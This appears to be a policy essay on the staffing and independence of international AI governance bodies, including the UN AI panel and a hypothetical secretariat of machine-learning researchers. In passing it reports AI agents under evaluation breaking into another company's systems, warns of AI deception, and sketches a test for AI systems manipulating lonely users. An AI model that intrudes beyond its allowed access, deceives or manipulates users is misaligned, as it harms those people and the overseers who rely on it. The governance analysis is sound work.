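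The people who write and advise on these reports overlap. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Australian member of the UN panel is from the national research agency CSIRO, as was Australia's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) shares at least seven contributors with the Safety Report, including Bengio and Russell.

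Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The UN panel and the Safety Report both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before they have good evidence or risk acting too late, but the panel cites the Safety Report for this idea. If the errors in two reports had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the two together would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent reports.

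### National institutes

Several governments have set up AI security or safety institutes, whose staff often test AI systems directly. These staff decide what to test for, so their training may matter more than the training of people who write international reports. But no institute seems to have published a breakdown of its staff by discipline. The Safety Report lists nine people from the UK institute by name only, and staff who run a secretariat may have very different training from those who test models.

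An institute is more likely to publish its total number of technical staff than a breakdown by profession. That total could include machine-learning researchers, security engineers and biologists, who would worry about different things, so it would not show how similar the staff's professional backgrounds are. The UN panel reported that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand how quickly AI is changing. A new institute may therefore have good reason to hire machine-learning researchers first, even if its staff then come from few professions for some years.

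### The dispute over independence

Critics of the panel have objected to the financial interests of its members and donors, and to the similarity of its members' training. These problems are easy to confuse, but a university computer scientist with no industry money still shares that training, while a children's rights researcher funded by an AI company would have a financial interest despite a different background. Publishing declarations of interest, or asking members to withdraw from some decisions, would help with financial interests but would not address the problem of 30 people having learned the same method.

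Most of the public dispute has concerned money. Oweke pointed out that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, according to the members' biographies). Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The panel had also not published its members' interests. They called this a lack of transparency and said it was "not evidence of capture". The article discloses that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

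In its FAQ, the UN says the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It also says it doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. This only partly meets the demands of Tucker and colleagues, who want the declarations published and a standing committee to act on them.

The dispute sharpened in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such conflicts are a good reason for stricter rules, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

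It is also unclear which way financial interests would bias the panel. People with a stake in AI companies might want it to play down the dangers, but Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that warnings about catastrophe work as free advertising because they make the product sound powerful. If financial interests can explain both alarm and reassurance, the panel's conclusions can't show whether those interests influenced it.

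### Does the membership explain the conclusions?

Two criticisms connect the panel's conclusions to its members' outlook. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel had emphasized advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matched the research of some of its most prominent members. The page counts give this criticism little support, since human rights, culture and child safety take up five of the 18 pages on the seven domains. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel warned against relying on AI developers' own tests but drew heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This could be a professional habit, since benchmark scores are the usual evidence in machine learning, but they may also be the only figures available on the newest models.

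Salvaggio criticizes how the UN panel defined AI. In 2019 the OECD defined it as a system that works toward "human-defined objectives", while the panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and did not mention the people who design them. Salvaggio connects this with Bengio's concern about AI systems that behave in ways their designers didn't expect. However, the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. Machine-learning textbooks have also long described programs as learning from experience, so the wording could come from the profession in general. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel did address the designers' role elsewhere, blaming harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions".

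Comparing the two reports seems a better test, but their instructions explain most of the difference. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The General Assembly had asked the panel for a much broader report. Bengio led both, so the chair's training can't explain the difference in scope. It might explain why both reports pay attention to loss of control, but so might the evidence, which they largely share.

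The co-chairs' statements at the launch in July fit their backgrounds fairly well. As quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio stressed deceptive behavior by AI systems and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". But their differences may have other causes, and both signed the same report.

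Researchers therefore can't use the available evidence to link either group's membership to any conclusion it reached. Unlike the IMF's mission chiefs, the panel's members have no individual records to compare. They have published one joint report, which they describe as a "broad consensus", and it doesn't record who disagreed about what. If the panel published its disagreements, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, researchers could check whether members from computing tended to take one side.

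The panel's choice of topics may be informative sooner. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned briefs on topics including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Its first brief, published in September, was *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which reports that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Almost any group of experts would have wanted to examine that. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027. If by then it has published more briefs on loss of control and none on child safety or the environment, its critics will have a stronger case.

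## A secretariat drawn from machine-learning researchers

No international organization has a permanent staff made up mainly of machine-learning researchers. The UN panel's members come mostly from computing, but they are unpaid advisers with jobs elsewhere. Any claim about how such a secretariat would behave is therefore an inference from surveys of AI researchers, studies of their papers, and analogies with the IMF's economists, the WHO's medical advisers and the IAEA's engineers.

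### Proposals that would need such a staff

The best-known idea for a joint project is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the phrase covers several projects. One would only supply computing power to large research projects. Another would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a third would study how to understand and control AI systems. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a consortium of countries for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

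An international project could have 100 member governments while hiring nearly all its researchers from four companies. It might still seem more legitimate than a project run by one company or country, especially if its members included accountable governments from every region.

Other proposals would slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. That month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If governments agreed to either plan, someone would have to check that companies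 and countries complied.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding powers to examine the developers' case that a system is safe. The proposal is modelled on the US practice of appointing experts to oversee nuclear safety, but the paper acknowledges that deciding who counts as an expert is much harder for AI's large-scale risks. It suggests the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and independent American groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI as possible sources of experts. People from these organizations would know a great deal about testing AI systems, but they would probably also have read the same papers and used similar methods.

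A laboratory modelled on CERN needs people who can build AI systems, so a staff with a large majority of machine-learning researchers would be no stranger than a majority of physicists at CERN. Professional homogeneity matters more in a body that writes rules, inspects companies or decides which risks deserve attention, because much of that work requires knowledge that machine-learning courses don't teach.

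### A small and concentrated pool

There seems to be no reliable public count of the people who have helped train the most advanced models. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates the size of a related group, the machine-learning research staff of consultancies. It puts their number at 1,121 (80 percent confidence interval 252 to 3,165) across 403 firms with about 3.27 million employees, or roughly one employee in 2,900. Many international organizations use consultants to fill gaps in other skills, but one that tried this for machine-learning research would find few such consultants.

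Experience with frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, is mostly found inside companies. Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper also reports that Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI. The 90 percent figure counts models rather than people, but a professor who has never worked with one of these companies is unlikely to have trained a frontier model.

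*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that the United States attracts the largest share of elite AI researchers and that most poorer countries have too few researchers at the leading conferences. China is the main exception to American dominance. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), which compares the history of computerized weather forecasting with AI, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek employs only domestic researchers, many of whom have never studied or worked at a university abroad. A secretariat that recruited in both countries could therefore have staff with more varied educational backgrounds than the IMF, whose economists mostly earned their doctorates in the United States or Britain. But the secretariat's staff would still share a discipline, and either government might refuse to let its best researchers join.

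*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. It found that the later papers had closer ties to elite universities, although the share with any university tie had fallen to 81 percent.

A secretariat could recruit instead from people who study the risks of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 such experts. Among those with a recorded employer, 45 percent worked at universities and only 4 percent at frontier AI companies. More than half of the panel listed governance failure as an area of expertise. These experts have fewer ties to the companies and probably know more about government, but few currently work where the most advanced models are trained. They are also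 no more international. Of the 211 with a recorded region, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa.

### What the researchers share

Machine-learning researchers measure progress largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A researcher who proposes a new method shows that it scores higher than the old ones. This practice has worked very well for improving AI systems, and it makes claims easy to check.

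Birhane and colleagues read the main sections of the 100 papers in their sample sentence by sentence and recorded every quality that the writers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, generalization (working on new data) in 89 percent, quantitative evidence in 85 percent and efficiency in 84 percent. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no social need that the work might serve, and 98 percent mentioned no possible harm.

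These figures describe what researchers put into short conference papers, which they write to please reviewers. The newest papers are from 2019. Someone who cares about justice may still leave it out of a paper on faster training. The annotators agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained, although they agreed more on the overall ranking.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison with other disciplines. A hundred influential papers in chemistry or pure mathematics might mention justice just as rarely. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of study by using software to find values in abstracts from different parts of computer science, but it leaves other disciplines to future work. Birhane and colleagues had tried simpler automatic methods and found that they missed subtly expressed values.

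Machine-learning conferences and journals are often reluctant to accept papers about applications that use no new method, according to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025). This is reasonable, because such papers may teach other machine-learning researchers little. But a researcher who spends two years finding out how a charity uses a model may publish less than a colleague who improved a benchmark score. A secretariat that judged applicants by their publications would therefore give less weight to knowledge of how models are used.

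Several researchers have criticized their own field's habits. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites earlier complaints that researchers chase record scores and all use similar approaches. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues objected that the dominant vision of AI pursued "artificial metrics" and concentrated decisions in an "engineering elite".

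Many researchers also have ties to the companies they might oversee. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19. Counting corporate funding as well, 79 percent of the later papers had a corporate tie. Such ties make it more likely that staff learned what is normal and safe from the same few employers, but they do not show bias, since a former employee may be a company's best-informed critic.

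Where researchers work seems to be linked to how they expect AI to develop. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews about AI systems that carry out AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Interviewees at frontier companies regularly discussed this with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to. Academics were systematically skeptical. The difference could come from socialization, from seeing unreleased models, or from selection, since people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join a company pursuing it. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate these explanations.

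Machine-learning researchers as a whole have no settled view of how AI's capabilities will grow. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, although they answered before the advances of 2026. The staff of a secretariat that hired only from frontier companies might have far more uniform expectations than the wider profession.

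### Wide disagreement about risk

Machine-learning researchers disagree about the dangers of AI at least as much as economists disagree about capital flows. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the survey's results, a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high estimates.

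About 20,000 researchers were invited, and only around 14 percent took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association mentioned above, declined because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction. If other skeptics also declined, the survey overstates the profession's concern. But researchers who thought the subject silly might have answered just to say so, and nobody knows which group was larger.

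The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a very different answer to a similar question, with an average estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began. People who attend such events are not typical, and most secretariats would recruit more carefully, but a new body's first applicants are likely to be people who already care about its mission. Its staff could be much more worried than AI researchers in general, or much less worried if it recruited mainly for technical achievement.

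*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Studies of economists have the same difficulty separating the effects of training from those of selection.

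Company and university researchers also differ on more ordinary questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25 percent of AI industry workers thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public and were even more likely to want companies to get the creator's permission. The researchers who ran the survey thought "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out this range of opinion.

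*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by late 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, though a large minority did not.

Some worries about AI don't depend on technical training. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026, and on one question the AI experts were closer to skilled outsiders than to the public. The median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, gave 70 percent, and the general public's figure was 35 percent.

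*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the clearest evidence that computer scientists do not think only about technology. Its three writers, all computer scientists, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want researchers to ask next how testing could become quicker. They also call for reform of existing institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

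However, their own account suggests that this outlook is uncommon. They founded a research organization partly because they thought too few people took seriously both the technology and the obstacles to using it. In their view, many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics believe that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

The IMF's economists argued for years about how fast countries should free capital flows, but mostly agreed that they should do so eventually. Machine-learning researchers could likewise disagree about the size of a danger but agree that the way to study it is to measure what AI systems can do. Even Kapoor and colleagues plan to run frequent tests of AI agents, although they also plan to measure AI's effects on work and institutions.

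### What such a staff might overlook

No such secretariat exists, so researchers can document only gaps in the profession's current work or mistakes at older organizations. Using those gaps to predict how a future staff would behave is conjecture.

| Possible omission | What researchers have documented | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Law and treaty practice | AI researchers in one set of interviews doubted fixed prohibitions and preferred transparency | The staff would propose reporting rules without planning how to enforce them |
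| Inspection craft | Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked only what Iraq declared | The staff would test the models that companies provide and seldom look for others |
| How organizations adopt AI | Machine-learning publications give little room to studies of how people use existing methods | The staff would expect a new capability to change hospitals and offices too soon |
| Effects in poorer countries | Most poorer countries have few researchers at the leading conferences | The staff would be slow to notice harm there |
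| Harms without a benchmark | 98 of 100 influential papers mentioned no possible harm | The staff would treat what it had not measured as unimportant |

The preference for transparency is the closest thing to a doctrine in this evidence. The 25 people interviewed about automated AI research doubted that governments could make "red lines", or fixed prohibitions, work. They may be right, but companies can also break a duty to report. A treaty lawyer would ask who receives the report, who may challenge it and what happens when a government refuses to send one. At the IMF and the World Bank, disputes over a few words in the founding treaty lasted for decades. A poor definition in a treaty can be harder to replace than one in a machine-learning paper, because the change may require the consent of every member.

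People without diplomatic experience may also misjudge how a proposal will look abroad. *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government, and China called the campaign for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The signatories may have expected this reaction and chosen the government with the most influence over their employers, so the example doesn't show that they overlooked it.

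Inspection poses a different problem because machine-learning researchers usually evaluate a model that someone has given them, much as IAEA inspectors once measured the uranium that a government had declared. Even a perfect test of that model would not detect a second one in an undeclared data center. Some researchers, especially those who work on computer security, would think of this immediately, but as in Iraq, they could do little about their suspicions without access to undeclared sites.

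Good test results can also mislead people about how a system will perform once an organization uses it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's internal tests and far worse in hospitals. The failure is documented, and computer scientists publicized it, so the profession can notice such cases. It is conjecture that a secretariat staffed by machine-learning researchers would notice them less often than a mixed group that included, say, hospital managers.

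The evidence on poorer countries shows who is present but not what they would say. A Kenyan researcher at a company in California may know no more than her American colleagues about how farmers in Kenya use AI advice. Working in a country office did not help World Bank staff predict poor people's views. Recruiting more researchers from Africa would improve the nationality figures, but finding out about harms there would also take fieldwork.

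### Measuring what has no obvious score

Adding more benchmarks may not solve the last problem in the table. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, because people most want to know about contested ideas such as fairness or harm. Their method separates four levels that researchers often conflate.

Suppose the secretariat has to find out whether AI systems manipulate their users. The four levels would look like this:

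1. The background concept is the loose set of things people mean by "manipulation", which might include lying, flattery and exploiting loneliness.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "changing a person's decision by means the person would object to if they knew about them".
3. The measurement instrument is the test itself, perhaps 500 simulated conversations and a set of instructions for scoring them.
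4. The measurements are the scores, for example that a system manipulated the user in 60 of the 500 conversations.

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from a broad concept to a way of measuring it, with little explicit definition in between. If the secretariat did this, its test might count only false statements. A system that never lied but told lonely users that nobody else understood them would then get a perfect score. Staff could improve the test for years without noticing the omission, because the scores would not reveal it.

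The second level is also where other professions can contribute most easily. A psychologist or a consumer lawyer can dispute a definition of manipulation without being able to write the software that tests for it.

A drawback of the remedy is that a secretariat that waited for agreement on how to define manipulation might never test anything, since social scientists have argued for decades about how to define intelligence and well-being. A rough test with a published definition would at least let critics see what it covers. The evidence that researchers take the shortcut is reasonably good, since it comes from people who work on evaluation, but they describe what researchers "appear to" do and don't count how often.

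### Setting a computing-power threshold

To see how professions differ, suppose governments have agreed that companies must report any large training run, and the secretariat has to decide which runs count as large. It would probably use computing power as the measure, since that is easier to measure than an AI system's abilities and depends on specialized chips that few companies make.

A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

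operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the staff set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the company training this model would have to report it.

Machine-learning researchers would quickly see that the threshold will become outdated. If better methods halve the computing power needed for the same abilities each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take only 1.5 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the threshold. The obvious solution is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

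An economist would then ask who pays for the safety documents that accompany each report. Suppose the documents cost $2 million to prepare and the original run cost $100 million, so they add 2 percent. If computing gets 25 percent cheaper each year and the amount needed for the same capability halves each year, an equally capable model costs only about $5.3 million to train three years later, and the same documents add 38 percent. A large company would hardly notice, but a university or a small firm in a poorer country might give up. A simpler report for small developers would reduce the problem, though a large company might then try to pass its models off as a small developer's.

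| Profession | Questions about the threshold |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Does computing power still predict dangerous abilities? Do operations after the main training run count? Can a developer transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one? |
| Lawyer | If three subsidiaries in three countries each do part of the training, is that one run or three? Who may change the number without renegotiating the agreement? What follows a breach? |
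| Inspector | How would staff learn about an undeclared data center? Can they measure the computing themselves, or must they trust the company's records? Whom may they interview, and how much notice must they give? |
| Economist | Will companies stop just below the threshold? Who bears the cost of reporting? Will training move to countries outside the agreement? |

The lawyer's question about subsidiaries could determine whether the threshold works. If the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations are split equally among three data centers and the rule counts each site separately, each reports 4 × 10²⁵ and stays under the limit. The IAEA made nearly the same mistake when it counted the uranium in each Iraqi reactor separately.

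Machine-learning researchers could think of many of the other questions themselves, particularly the one about companies stopping just below the limit, because they are used to systems that exploit a badly chosen target. Lawyers would not always help, since those at the IAEA once shared the inspectors' assumptions. A mixed staff makes it more likely that someone asks each question before the rule takes effect.

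Only the machine-learning researchers are likely to know whether the computing power used to train a model is a good measure of its abilities. If abilities came to depend mostly on computing power used after training, the secretariat could have a precise legal definition, thorough inspections and a fair system of costs for a quantity that no longer indicated what a model could do.

### The danger of too little technical expertise

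The best argument against worrying too much about professional homogeneity is that an AI secretariat would oversee companies that know far more about their own systems than any outsider does. If its staff can't tell whether a safety test was easy or whether a company left out its worst results, they will have to accept what the company tells them. Hiring staff from a broad range of professions won't help if they all rely on the same misleading report.

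Claims about AI are often hard to judge without technical skill. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined one such claim by Google and stressed the importance of independent evaluation. Assessing such a claim means finding out how much of the code was new, how well it worked and how much people helped. A diplomat could ask those questions but probably couldn't check the answers.

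The older cases also support this argument. The IMF had too few financial specialists before 2008. In Iraq, extra lawyers could not have replaced the enrichment veteran who recognized the buildings at Tarmiya.

When posts and qualified people are scarce, a secretariat has to choose between professions. Suppose it has 50 posts and must oversee five companies, and examining each company's systems properly takes eight machine-learning researchers. It needs 40 of them, which leaves ten posts for everyone else. If it reserved half of its posts for other professions, its 25 machine-learning researchers could properly examine only three companies, and it would have little way to check what the other two told it. A larger budget would remove the conflict in principle, but the secretariat would still have to find the researchers and persuade them to leave better-paid jobs.

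A joint AGI project would worsen the shortage by hiring the same people its overseers need. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that many or even most AI company employees may have been drafted into the project, so it suggests drawing the project's board from independent research groups.

Technical staff are not automatically a safeguard, though. Many would come from the companies under inspection, and some would hope to return. They might share a former employer's assumptions about which risks are realistic, just as IMF economists trusted regulators who had learned the same economics. Excluding recent employees would reduce this danger but shrink an already small pool of candidates. AI systems could do some of the technical checking, but the most capable ones belong to those companies.

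In its early years, a body that inspects AI developers or sets technical limits would probably be in more danger from being misled than from the omissions caused by its staff's shared training. It could borrow a treaty lawyer from a foreign ministry within weeks, but it would have much more trouble finding someone who has trained a frontier model and is free to inspect others. The omissions would matter more later, once staff had started to choose their own successors and treat their first methods as settled.

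The argument is much weaker for a body that studies AI's effects on jobs, schools or elections. Companies know their models better than outsiders do, but they have no such advantage in knowing how a school district in Peru uses them. A secretariat of machine-learning researchers would itself lack expertise on those subjects.
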